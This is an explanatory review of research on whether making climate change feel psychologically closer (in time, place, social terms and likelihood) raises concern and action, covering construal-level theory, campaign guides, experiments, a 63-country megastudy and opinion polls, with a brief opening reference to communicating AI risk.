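# Making climate change feel closer: the theory, the experiments and what they imply for presenting AI risk as imminent

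## What psychological distance is and why campaigners tried to reduce it

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) distinguishes four ways something can be distant: in time, in space, socially, and in how hypothetical it seems. Guides to climate communication have long told campaigners to reduce these distances, on the assumption that people neglect what seems remote. Anyone who warns the public about serious harm from advanced AI also has to decide whether to present that harm as near.

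A heatwave forecast for 2080 is distant in time. For someone in New York, a flood in Bangladesh is distant in space. A failed harvest is socially distant for readers whose lives are nothing like the farmers', even if they all live in the same country. Hypothetical distance concerns likelihood, so the collapse of an ocean current feels remote if it seems that it may never happen.

In *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2021) trace the idea back more than fifty years to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's field theory. They also note that the four distances tend to increase together, so events in the far future usually feel less certain too. But an event can be close in some ways and distant in others. For example, a flood last week on another continent is recent and certain but geographically distant.

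Researchers usually measure felt distance by asking people about it. In *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019), participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Climate change will not change my life, or my family's lives anytime soon", and moved a slider between "right now" and "in the very distant future" to show when they expected impacts. Such answers reflect people's beliefs about the facts as well as their feelings, which complicates much of what follows.

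According to construal-level theory, which Trope and Liberman's paper sets out, the farther away a thing is, the more abstractly people think about it. People directly experience only the present moment, so they have to construct a mental picture of everything else. The theory's term for this picture is a construal, which is high-level when it is abstract and low-level when it is concrete.

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks less about why the event matters and more about practical details, such as what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. According to the theory, a wedding should also seem more abstract if it is abroad, is a stranger's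 or may never happen.

Calderon and colleagues call this the direct effect of distance, and whether it exists is now in serious doubt. The theory also predicts what they call downstream consequences, which are changes in how people predict, judge and choose once they think more abstractly.

### How the advice took hold

Shome and Marx (2009) gave an early version of the advice in *The Psychology of Climate Change Communication*, a guide for scientists, journalists, educators and political aides published by the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions (CRED) at Columbia University. They started from a July 2007 survey of Americans, in which 52 percent called climate change a "very serious threat" to plants and animals and 40 percent said the same of people in other countries, but only 19 percent said so of themselves and their families and 18 percent of their own community. Shome and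 Marx concluded that Americans did not see climate change as a local issue. However, these ratings measure how serious people thought the threat was, and an American in 2007 could reasonably have thought that other people were in more danger.

To make climate change feel closer, the guide recommends local examples, such as talking to Americans about drought in the Southwest before drought in Africa, and telling New Yorkers what a rising sea will do to their subway. Extreme weather also offers "teachable moments", as long as communicators don't claim that climate change caused a particular storm.

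For distance in time, Shome and Marx drew on discounting, the tendency to give an outcome less weight the later it comes. They report that the average person sees little difference between $250 now and $366 in a year, or between 21 days of clean air this year and 35 days next year. The money figures imply an annual interest rate of about 46 percent. So a harm seems much less serious when campaigners place it in the future.

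Shome and Marx also suggested using discounting to the campaigner's advantage. People discount future costs as well as future harms, so a campaigner who wants homeowners to insulate should ask them to make a binding booking for an energy assessment three or six months ahead. Later summaries tend to keep the advice to make the harm feel near but leave out the advice to make the effort feel far away.

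Five years later, CRED and the American non-profit ecoAmerica used the language of psychological distance in *Connecting on Climate* (2014). The guide has a chapter headed "Bring Climate Impacts Close to Home", names the four dimensions of distance and calls climate change a prime example of a psychologically distant phenomenon. It advises communicators to compare future sea levels to a flood that people remember, show them a map of their own neighbourhood under water, and ask them to list what a hazard would do to their homes. One of its examples is the "blue line" project, in which artists and scientists paint the height of future seas on waterfront buildings.

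The guide attaches conditions to this advice. Vivid local impacts without an available local response are likely to produce "emotional overload and paralysis", so each impact should be presented with a solution that matches the scale of the problem. Campaigners who dwell on a recent disaster can look as if they are exploiting it. When a predicted storm never arrives, people may trust the next warning less.

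The guide also advises campaigners to focus "on the 'What,' Not the 'When'", by describing what the next major flood will do to a town and leaving out the chance that it comes this year, because people misread probabilities. So "closer", in this guide, mostly means local, personal and concrete, and does not mean putting an early date on the harm. Warning that a danger is due within a few years is therefore rather different from painting a blue line on a wall.

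The advice spread widely. Climate Outreach, a British charity, tells communicators that "localising" climate change helps it feel less far away. A handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, describes people as seeing global warming as "distant from their day-to-day experiences", according to the news site Grist. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), the paper Grist was reporting on, reviewed guides written for audiences as varied as health experts, transport workers and astronauts. Of the guides that recommended talking about local impacts, 6 percent mentioned that the strategy lacked solid evidence.

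### The chain of claims

Researchers sometimes call the strategy "proximising". Its advocates often leave its psychology unstated, as Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, complain, and their reconstruction is the most useful thing to have in hand when reading the experiments. Slightly simplified, it has four steps:

1. People see climate change as distant.
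2. A message can make it feel closer.
3. When it feels closer, people find it more relevant to themselves and become more concerned.
4. Concern makes them act, whether by changing their own behaviour, giving money or supporting a policy.

Each step is a separate empirical claim that needs its own evidence. Polls have put the first in dispute. The second could be true and the third false if people come to accept that floods will reach their town but remain more worried about the rent. The fourth depends on whether people see anything worth doing.

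Construal-level theory, which is not on this list, links distance to abstraction, and abstraction to the considerations that people weigh. Wang and colleagues' 2021 primer gives the example of a public protest. Someone deciding whether to attend a protest next year is likely to weigh stable considerations, such as how much the cause matters. If the protest is tomorrow, the convenience of the location counts for more. Whether nearness makes that person more likely to go depends on how committed they are and how convenient the location is. A committed supporter who faces a three-hour bus ride may be less likely to go if the protest is tomorrow than if it is next year, while a lukewarm supporter who lives nearby may be more likely to go.

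Brügger and colleagues likewise argue that, on this theory, making climate change feel closer should have no direct effect on people's overall willingness to act. Keller (2023), in *Helpful Abstraction, Barrier to Urgency, or Both?*, also notes that the theory does not predict whether a distant picture of climate change motivates people more or less than a near one.

The 2014 guide therefore took its four dimensions from one body of work and its prediction from another source. Discounting predicts that a harm will weigh more when it is sooner. People also tend to give less weight to uncertain outcomes, which leads to a similar prediction about likelihood. Neither tendency predicts much about place or social closeness, the distances that local messages mainly try to reduce. The advice may still be right, but campaigners cannot cite construal-level theory to support it, so the case has to rest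 on experiments.

### Surveys, experiments and sizes of effect

Much of the early support for the advice came from surveys, which found that people who feel closer to climate change also tend to be more concerned about it. This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Closeness may cause concern. Concern may cause closeness, since worried people read more about climate change and notice more of its effects. Or a third factor, such as doubt about climate change, may influence both. Wang and colleagues suggest in their primer that a high distance score may partly express scepticism, along the lines of "it isn't real, and if it is, it won't affect me". A local flood map would not necessarily reduce that scepticism.

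A randomised experiment deals with the problem by assigning messages to people at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in politics, age and prior concern, so a later difference between them is probably due to the message.

In 2019, Wang and colleagues published two surveys and an experiment. In the first survey, of 217 Australians, people who felt farther from climate change were less willing to make sacrifices for the environment. That particular relationship did not reappear in the second survey, of 216 people. In the experiment, with 319 people, the researchers varied how far off in time climate change seemed and how abstractly participants thought about it. Neither change increased pro-environmental behaviour such as donating.

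How much a null result like that should count depends on the size of effect that the experiment could have detected. Two measures of effect size recur in this literature. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. For example, if support for a carbon tax on a scale from 0 to 100 has a standard deviation of 25, and people who saw a message average 55 while those who didn't average 50, then d is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the message will be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect.

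For comparison, Calderon and colleagues give d = 0.92 for the effect of time on abstraction in a founding experiment from 1998. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person thinking about the distant future would think more abstractly than one thinking about the near future about 74 times in 100. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment, d was 0.08, or 52 times in 100. An experiment with 319 people split into two equal groups has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of roughly d = 0.3, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect.

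The second measure, r, describes how closely two things go together. It ranges from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose that felt closeness and concern correlate at r = 0.3. Then about 60 of every 100 people who feel closer to climate change than the typical person will also be more concerned than the typical person, compared with 50 by chance. With equal groups, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1.

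A message that makes climate change feel closer can have almost no effect on action, even if closeness raises concern and concern leads to action, because the effect can shrink at each step. Suppose the message makes climate change feel closer by d = 0.3, closeness affects concern with a strength of 0.4, and concern affects action with a strength of 0.3. These numbers are invented, but none is unusually low for psychology. If the message works only through this chain, its effect on action is the product of the three, 0.036 of a standard deviation, and an experiment would need more than 20,000 people to detect it reliably.

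A manipulation check measures whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change. In these studies, researchers ask people how distant climate change feels after they have read the message. Without this check, a null result is ambiguous, because the message may have failed to reduce distance, or it may have reduced distance without affecting the outcome being studied.

The study by Calderon and colleagues is a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed and accepted its plan before the researchers collected any data. The journal had therefore committed to publishing the results even if they were disappointing, and the researchers could not switch to an outcome that came out better without disclosing it.

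A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages or interventions against a shared control group. Comparing messages across separate small studies is unreliable because the studies differ in sample, questions and year. A megastudy removes those differences. But a local message may do well in a megastudy because it is vivid or better written, and without a manipulation check nobody can tell whether distance contributed.

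## The case for making climate change feel closer

Supporters of the strategy start from the fact that cutting emissions takes money and effort now, while most of the benefit arrives decades later, much of it for people elsewhere. The textbook chapter *The psychology of time, climate change, and human behavior* notes that carbon dioxide may take decades or centuries to have its full warming effect, whereas governments face voters every four or five years. Climate Outreach adds that people have a "finite pool of worry", so other troubles displace concern about the climate, and that uncertain projections leave room for wishful thinking. A message that made the damage feel present and personal could help with all of these problems.

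Construal-level theory does not predict that closeness leads to action, so supporters need another reason to expect it. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, take one from Locke and Latham's goal-setting theory. People with a specific goal tend to outperform people told to do their best, because a vague goal lets each person decide what counts as success. People are also more likely to act if they have planned when and how they will do so. Spence and colleagues connect such specific thinking with psychological closeness, and infer that closeness should encourage action.

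The inference has a gap, though, because research on goals is about giving people a specific task, and a flood map only shows them a specific threat. Residents who know exactly which streets will flood may still have no idea what to do about it.

### What the surveys found

Spence and colleagues also supplied the survey evidence that later papers cite most readily. Between January and March 2010, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people in Great Britain, using quotas to make the sample nationally representative. The survey covered all four kinds of distance, along with concern about climate change and willingness to act on it. People who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned, as supporters would expect.

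In one exception, people who thought climate change would hit developing countries hardest were more prepared to act, even though that belief places the harm far from Britain. Perhaps they knew more about the subject, since the belief is largely accurate, or perhaps the unfairness moved them. Spence and colleagues concluded that communicators should highlight both local and distant impacts where appropriate, a more moderate recommendation than the slogan "bring it home".

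They also point to their own earlier finding that experience of flooding is related to how people see climate change and how prepared they are to act on it. Supporters like this evidence because worrying about the climate doesn't cause a flood, which makes it harder to argue that the concern came first. But people who live on flood plains may differ from other people in many ways, and having your home flooded is a much stronger stimulus than reading a leaflet.

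*The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies published by November 2019. In general, people were more inclined to cut emissions or prepare for warming when climate change felt near and concrete. In some studies, however, people saw climate change as real and tangible but did nothing, and in others people acted despite seeing it as remote. Many of the 19 were surveys, which, like the British one, make it hard to tell whether feeling closer to climate change causes people to act.

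### Experiments that changed the distance

In *The Future is Now*, Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) randomly assigned 333 Australian residents to watch one of two videos, which presented climate change as either near or distant. They then measured how distant its impacts felt, how concerned people were and whether they intended to reduce their emissions. The near version led to more concern and stronger intentions, and the measures of felt distance accounted for the difference. This single experiment tests nearly the whole chain of claims, but it did not measure whether people went on to reduce their emissions.

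Jones and colleagues separated felt distance into four components, and only uncertainty and social distance explained the video's effect. Once their statistical model took account of these two, knowing which video people had watched did not further help predict their concern or intentions. Distance in time and place, which flood maps and early dates are meant to reduce, did not explain the effect, so the detailed results give less support to local campaigns. The video may have worked mainly by persuading people that climate change is real and affects people like them.

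The experiment also compared a near video with a distant one but had no control group that watched neither. The difference in concern could therefore have arisen because the distant video lowered it. A campaigner would want to know how the near video compares with saying nothing, or with an ordinary climate message.

Supporters still argue that distance in time matters. In *Wrinkles in Time and Drops in the Bucket*, Soliman, Alisat and colleagues (2018) include among the barriers that reduce people's motivation to act the feeling that the problem is far in the future and the feeling that anything one person does is only a drop in the bucket. A message that makes the harm feel closer addresses only the first of these.

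*Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* (Heinz, Koessler and Engel, 2023) describes the neatest experiment on geographical distance. Earlier studies had often changed the harm along with the distance, for example by comparing a local beetle infestation with melting polar ice. In this experiment, everyone read the same interview with a flood victim, but the victim's name and home varied. One group read about Paul Weber from the small German town of Rhüden, another about Samudra Sudarshan from Hatipara in India, and a third about a Samudra Sudarshan who lived in Germany. The analysis covered 383 people living in Germany, who also wrote a short newspaper article about the flood to help them absorb the name and place.

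Afterwards, participants could leave an email address to receive a link to a climate petition. When the victim was Paul Weber, 31 percent did so, compared with 17 percent when he was Samudra Sudarshan in India. Each group had about 130 people, so the difference amounts to roughly 20 people, but it remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Participants could also donate up to €5 of their payment to a carbon-offsetting organisation, and rate 12 policies such as higher carbon taxes and a ban on domestic flights. The victim's identity had no detectable effect on donations or policy ratings.

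Heinz and colleagues think the pattern arises because leaving an email address takes almost no effort. Rating a policy is also easy, but the researchers had chosen policies that would require some sacrifice from people if a government adopted them. If the researchers are right, making climate change feel closer can prompt small gestures but has much less influence over anything that requires a large sacrifice.

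They also traced the effect to location. Moving Samudra Sudarshan from Germany to India reduced interest in the petition, while changing the German victim's name to an Indian one did not. Jones and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with social distance accounting for the effect and location for none of it. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which is right, so a campaigner can't tell from them which kind of distance to reduce.

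Another approach is to ask people to write a letter to the future, which ties a remote date to somebody they care about. In a randomised experiment, one group wrote such a letter, another wrote an essay about climate change and a control group did neither. Both writing tasks made people more willing to donate to efforts to cut emissions. Since the essay also worked, the imagined reader may not be essential, and a few minutes spent concentrating on future risks could be enough.

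### The 63-country megastudy

These experiments used different samples and measures. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions in a single study of 59,440 people in 63 countries, between July 2022 and July 2023. Behavioural scientists had proposed the interventions, one of which explicitly aimed to decrease psychological distance. Donald Hine, a co-author of the Australian video experiment, helped design that intervention. The control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

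The distance exercise began with a paragraph stating that humans are the main driver of climate change and that it already affects every region of the world. Participants then read about two recent disasters in their own part of the world. Americans, for example, read about the 2021 heatwave and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Next, participants ticked the aspects of life they thought climate change affects, on a list including food production and mental health, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. Finally, they imagined this happening today and wrote a few sentences about what it would mean for themselves, their friends and family, and their community.

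The researchers measured belief by asking people to rate the accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", from 0 to 100. The distance exercise raised the average by 2.3 points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.9, the largest gain of the 11. The gain was small, but average belief was already about 86, so most people had little room to move. It was greatest among people who were unsure, and the exercise also raised belief among people who started below 35.

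The letter exercise raised policy support the most. Participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child finding a letter from them at age 30, in about 2055. In the letter, they described what they had done and still wanted to do to leave a habitable planet, and how they hoped future generations would remember them. Support for nine policies, including carbon taxes and forest protection, rose by 2.6 points out of 100, with a range of 2.0 to 3.2. Most interventions did little to raise policy support among climate sceptics, but the letter raised it across nearly the whole range of prior belief. The distance exercise also raised policy support, but mainly among people with moderate to high belief.

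The last outcome required work. Participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. No intervention increased the number of pages completed compared with the control group, and several, including the distance exercise and the letter, appeared to reduce it.

Supporters nevertheless count the megastudy as their best evidence. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, acknowledge the reviews that question the importance of distance, but cite the megastudy in response. The distance exercise ranked first of the 11 interventions for belief. Nobel and Hiscox argue that the letter, which ranked first for policy support, also works by reducing distance, in this case the social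 distance between generations. The megastudy design makes the comparison fair, and the sample is far larger than in any of the earlier experiments. A gain of two or three points from an exercise of about five minutes could also matter if millions of people did it.

Critics have good answers to much of this. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure felt distance, so nobody can tell whether the distance exercise made climate change feel closer. The exercise also included much that was unrelated to distance. Participants read that humans are the main driver of climate change, and one of the four belief statements then asked whether human activities are causing it, so some of the gain may come from people repeating what they had just read. Another intervention in the same megastudy described floods and wildfires in participants' own country but presented them as a threat to the national way of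 life, and the researchers classified it under a different theory. Comparing the two interventions therefore reveals little about the effect of distance itself.

The letter is an even less certain case. It has people think about 2055 and doesn't mention harm arriving soon. It may work through what Hurlstone (2019), in *New paper in Global Environmental Change*, calls the legacy motive, the desire to leave something good behind. Writing down one's own efforts could also act as a commitment. Supporters can reasonably reply that a letter to a child one knows brings a distant generation closer, but that kind of closeness is quite different from harm arriving soon.

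The interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suspect that participants had limited time for the survey. When they adjusted for time spent, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the distance exercise and the letter did not. A second possibility is that picturing climate damage vividly makes planting a few trees seem futile. A third is that people who had just endorsed climate policies felt they had done enough. The researchers point out that, in every group, people who supported more policies also planted more trees. This is weak evidence against the third explanation, since people who care more about the climate would tend to do both.

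In the control group, 53 percent of people completed all eight pages and so had no room to improve. This helps explain why no intervention increased tree planting, but not why some reduced it. The results suggest that an exercise about local and personal harm shifts opinion slightly in many countries. In the one task that measured behaviour that takes effort, the exercise did not increase that behaviour and may have reduced it.

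### Personal relevance and imagined futures

In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) object that the tree task did not direct people towards actions they could repeat in everyday life. Their own experiment covered 12 such actions, including driving less, eating vegan meals and contacting elected representatives. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or a control group, and asked whether people intended to do more or less of each action.

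Some of the interventions tried to make climate change personally relevant. Participants read climate news headlines and wrote brief comments on why each mattered to them, or to people they knew. These two tasks increased people's willingness to share the headlines the most. Writing about people they knew raised willingness to share on social media by 16 percent relative to the control group. It also made participants more willing to share climate petitions, which they had not commented on.

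Imagining the future had a larger effect on intentions to act. In the most effective version, participants pictured themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Picturing a fictional character in the same future had a weaker effect. Writing a letter to a child they knew was a close second, and it also increased willingness to share information and made climate actions seem more worthwhile. These results are encouraging evidence for making the threat personal in campaigns.

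But Sinclair and colleagues also measured how distant climate change felt, and none of the interventions built mainly around the future made it feel closer in time, in place or socially. Imagining oneself in a bad future increased anger, fear and perceived risk, while the letter increased anger, hope and determination. It also strengthened efficacy, people's belief that they could act effectively. Sinclair and colleagues had expected these interventions to reduce felt distance, and they concluded that reducing it may not be necessary for motivating action.

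A supporter could object that everyone in the sample already believed in climate change and many may have felt close to it from the start, which would leave little distance to remove. Even so, their intentions changed while their felt distance didn't, so something else must have produced the change. The study also measured only intentions, minutes after the exercise, and it is easier to get people to intend to eat vegan dinners than to get them to do it.

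Taking part in the exercise may matter as well. In two survey experiments, Estruch-Garcia (2026) showed people in Spain information about alternative future climates. The information had no significant effect on their support for publicly funded climate initiatives or their willingness to contribute money. In the American experiment, the participants who responded had written themselves, or a child they knew, into the future. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies measured different outcomes and it is harder to pay money than to form an intention.

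### Local warnings about local dangers

The case for making climate change feel closer looks stronger when the aim is adaptation. Clearing dry leaves from the gutters makes a household's own roof less likely to catch fire, whereas cutting its emissions has no noticeable effect on its own climate. Brügger and colleagues argued that bringing climate change closer works only under certain conditions, which according to Nobel and Hiscox include that people care about the place and feel able to respond to the threat. A warning about someone's own home that includes instructions for protecting it should meet both conditions.

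Nobel and Hiscox tested such a warning with a large Australian bank. In December 2023, at the start of the bushfire season, the bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in fire-prone parts of New South Wales. Every email recommended clearing the gutters, keeping the lawn short and removing flammable objects, and linked to a page with more advice. The subject line and header named the customer's suburb for a randomly chosen half of the customers and were generic for the rest.

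Among customers whose subject line and header named their suburb, 0.96 percent (62 people) clicked the link, compared with 0.48 percent (31 people) of the others. That is about five extra clicks for every thousand emails. Nobel and Hiscox had planned to rely on visits to the page, but the bank's system missed some of them. Recorded visits were also higher among customers whose emails named their suburb, at 19 compared with 4. The difference in how many people opened the email was too small to distinguish from chance.

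Adding a place name doubled the response and took almost no effort, and these were real homeowners who didn't know that they were in an experiment. But it is unclear whether distance had anything to do with it. The body of both emails named the customer's suburb and warned that the property might be in a bushfire-prone area, so everyone who read that far received the same local warning. The experiment tested only whether the suburb should also appear at the top. A familiar name may simply catch the eye, whatever the email is about. Nobel and Hiscox did not measure how close the danger felt or whether anyone went on to take precautions such as clearing gutters.

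## The case that most people already see climate change as close

In their review, van Valkengoed and colleagues found little support for three assumptions behind campaigns to make climate change feel closer: that many people see it as a matter of remote places and the far future, that those people do less about it, and that bringing it closer will get them to do more. They concluded that reducing distance does not reliably increase climate action. The campaigns make sense only if the first assumption is true, and the review's evidence on it comes from opinion polls.

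### What the polls asked

The review covers 27 polls from places including China, the United States, Britain and Australia. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024), a summary for the British Psychological Society, reports that 12 of them showed a "consistent majority" who thought climate change was already happening, or would be within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. That is fewer than half of the polls, so how strongly this supports the case depends a lot on what each poll asked.

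The largest polls, in 2019 and 2021, had more than 100,000 participants in 121 countries, and 41 percent of them called climate change very serious for their country. These figures match the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and whose latest results appear in *Alone together* (2026). Gallup asks how serious a threat climate change poses to people in the respondent's own country over the next 20 years, and offers three answers: "very serious", "somewhat serious" and no threat. Someone who expects the first bad floods in 18 years, at the other end of the country, could honestly answer "very serious". The poll is good evidence that people take climate change seriously, but much weaker evidence that it feels near to them.

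In another poll in the review, 82 percent of Europeans, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents said climate change was having an impact on their everyday lives. Yet in a British poll, only 21 percent thought it had already affected them significantly. The word "significantly" may account for much of the difference, since respondents could count something as minor as an unusually warm October as an impact.

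In a 2010 British survey by Spence and colleagues, more than half of respondents expected to see effects of climate change where they lived, and they outnumbered those who thought the effects would fall mainly on developing countries. Yet later papers often cite the survey as evidence that people see climate change as distant, Van Valkengoed told Grist. As early as 1997, 48 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll believed that climate change had already begun.

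### Recent polls

Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries for the 2025 World Risk Poll. Worldwide, 40 percent of adults called climate change a very serious threat and 35 percent a somewhat serious one. The total of 75 percent is the highest since the poll began in 2019, largely because fewer people now say they don't know (11 percent, down from 18).

In high-income countries, however, the share who answered "very serious" fell from 54 percent in 2019 to 49 percent in 2025. In Britain, Canada and Spain it fell by at least 10 points between 2023 and 2025. The climate did not become safer in those two years, so the answers must reflect something besides the threat, perhaps competition from other worries.

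In April 2026, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and a partner centre at George Mason University interviewed 1,068 American adults for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). The same people answered all the questions, so their answers show how much the wording matters. The rows about future harm include everyone who expected at least a moderate amount.

| Belief about global warming | Share of Americans |
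|---|---|
| It is happening | 68% |
| It will harm future generations | 68% |
| It will harm people in developing countries | 62% |
| It will harm people in the United States | 58% |
| It will harm people in their community | 51% |
| It is harming people in the United States "right now" | 47% |
| They have personally experienced its effects | 46% |
| It will harm them personally | 45% |

Van Valkengoed and colleagues could cite the high figures at the top of this table, and their opponents could cite the low ones at the bottom. But the low figures partly reflect doubt about climate change itself. About 32 percent of Americans either think global warming isn't happening or don't know whether it is, and few of them are likely to expect harm from it. If nearly everyone who expects personal harm also thinks warming is happening, then about two-thirds of the Americans who accept it expect it to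 harm them.

So the review is right that most people who accept climate change don't see it as remote. But a campaign can be worthwhile without targeting a majority. Among Americans who accept global warming, the third who do see it as remote are tens of millions of people, and a message could be aimed at them.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Americans are also more likely to expect harm to strangers and descendants than to themselves, though the size of the gap depends on how much harm is counted. Verasight's *Half of Americans expect personal harm from climate change* (2026) found that 51 percent of 1,000 adults expected at least moderate harm to themselves. Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans say climate change will harm future generations* (2026), which uses the same March survey, found that about 65 percent expected that much harm to future generations. If we count only people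 who expect "a great deal" of harm, the figures are 18 percent for themselves and 46 percent for future generations, and the gap roughly doubles.

Bergquist, Sandlund and Bjälkebring found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis that pooled 83 studies with more than 70,000 participants in 17 countries. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*, participants in 81 of the studies rated their own risk as lower than other people's or than average. Of all participants, 65 percent did so. The gap was wider when people compared themselves with their fellow citizens or with humanity, and in countries where the overall risk is lower.

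Bergquist calls this a psychological bias, but the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk. A resident of Copenhagen who expects less harm than the average person worldwide is probably right. Even within a single town, most people can face below-average risk. If 20 of its 100 houses stand beside the river and face nearly all the flood risk, the other 80 households are right to rate their risk as below average. People can also think that others are in more danger and still believe they are in a lot of danger themselves.

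### Scales that misread people who expect both

Psychologists often measure felt distance with longer scales. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) covered 84 studies and found a flaw in several of these scales, which ask whether effects fall mostly nearby or mostly far away. Swiss pupils, for instance, rated the statement "Climate change is mostly affecting the area where I live". A pupil who expects melting glaciers at home and floods in Bangladesh would have to disagree, and that answer would count as a sign of distance. Iranian farmers rated nearly the reverse, "Climate change will mainly affect areas that are far away from here". The same pupil would disagree with that too, but this time the answer would count as a sign of closeness.

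The choice of scale can change how close the same people seem to climate change. Wang and colleagues (2019) gave Australians two scales. According to Keller and colleagues, these Australians seemed close to climate change on one scale, but on the other they seemed close in time and likelihood and geographically and socially distant.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking separately whether climate change is near and whether it is far. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, whose approach Keller and colleagues recommend, asked 4,225 Germans and 4,877 Americans whether climate change is already a serious problem and whether it will be a problem for future generations. They treated people who saw only a future problem as feeling little urgency, and people who saw both a present and a future problem as feeling a lot. By this measure, both samples saw climate change as close in time. The method also separates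 sceptics from people who accept climate change but see it only as a future problem.

Even a well-worded question about climate change can't show how often people think about it unprompted. When researchers had 92 German and Taiwanese students write down ten statements about climate change, the students tended to describe something relatively distant, especially in place. Respondents to the World Risk Poll named road accidents, crime, their health and the economy more often than climate change as risks to their daily safety. For people who already believe that the danger is near, a local message might work as a reminder, drawing their attention to climate change without changing how distant they think it is.

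### More and less exposed countries

Keller and colleagues found that people in relatively vulnerable countries tended to feel closer to climate change. Farmers in Ghana saw it as very near, and people in Peru expected severe effects both locally and worldwide, while Germans thought they were less likely to suffer than people worldwide. Iranian farmers were an exception and saw climate change as quite distant, but some of the statements they rated had the flaw just described.

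The World Risk Poll, which compares whole countries, shows almost no such pattern, with a correlation of only 0.06 between a country's vulnerability and the share of its people who see climate change as a threat. The samples may explain the conflict, because several of the studies in vulnerable countries surveyed farmers, whose income depends on the weather. The only two studies in the Gothenburg meta-analysis without the usual gap between self and others also surveyed farmers, in China and South Korea, whom climate change had directly affected. A person's own exposure may matter more than their country's.

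### What people think other people believe

Van Valkengoed also warned in the Grist interview that repeatedly saying the public sees climate change as distant could backfire. People who hear this may conclude that few others care, and do less themselves. Ben Newell, a cognitive psychologist, repeats the warning in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, but admits having used the idea of distance in talks because it gets a conversation going. The warning applies to what campaigners say about the public, not to materials such as flood maps.

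The warning is right only if people underestimate how much others care and this discourages them from acting. The World Risk Poll seems to show that they do underestimate it. In the poll, 51 percent of Americans call climate change a very serious threat, but only 10 percent think that most other Americans would say so. Lloyd's Register Foundation concludes that in rich countries, the worried majority believe they are in the minority.

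But that comparison is misleading, because the second question asks which answer most people would give, not how many people would give it. In France, 49 percent answered "very serious" and 14 percent thought that most people would. Those 14 percent were wrong, since 49 percent is not a majority, and the gap would have been larger if everyone had guessed correctly. Portugal is a clearer case, since 66 percent saw a very serious threat and only 24 percent thought that most others did. If we pool countries by income, the two figures are within five points of each other in every group except the high-income one.

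*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure, asking 3,653 people in 11 countries to estimate what percentage of their fellow citizens held various views. On average, people underestimated how many others think that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change, by between 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. This error is smaller than the World Risk Poll suggests. However, it concerns the causes of climate change, and people might be more or less accurate at judging how distant climate change seems to others.

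There is less evidence that such errors discourage action. Geiger and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of their participants the true percentage for their country. Among those who believed that humans contribute to climate change, this raised willingness to voice an opinion to strangers by about 0.05 standard deviations, an effect so small it could be zero. Their willingness to change how they live did not increase. Some earlier experiments had more encouraging results, but Geiger and colleagues point out that many gave participants invented figures, which may have made public agreement look stronger than it is.

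Hearing that most people agree with you made little difference in this experiment, so hearing that most people feel far from the problem may also do little harm. But the experiment didn't test that second message, and discouraging news could have a stronger effect than encouraging news. The warning is plausible, and campaigners lose little by following it, but these studies don't show that it is true.

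### Whether personal distance is what matters

Supporters can accept the polls but reply that what matters is whether people expect climate change to affect them personally. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* describes this reasoning: Americans still expect climate change to harm others more than themselves, even though communities across the country have already suffered considerable damage, so messages should be local and personal. Nobel and Hiscox similarly argue that climate change can feel distant in several ways, whatever people believe about when it began.

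The American polls partly support this reply, since fewer than half of respondents in the April survey expected even moderate harm to themselves. However, people don't need to feel personally threatened to support climate policy. In some of the surveys that Reynolds describes, people who expected serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves strongly supported it. Brügger, Morton and Dessai asked British and Swiss residents about local and worldwide risks separately, and according to Keller and colleagues, support for policy was linked especially to the worldwide risks. This makes sense for a carbon tax, because most of the people who benefit from it are strangers to the person paying it, but personal risk should matter more for adaptation.

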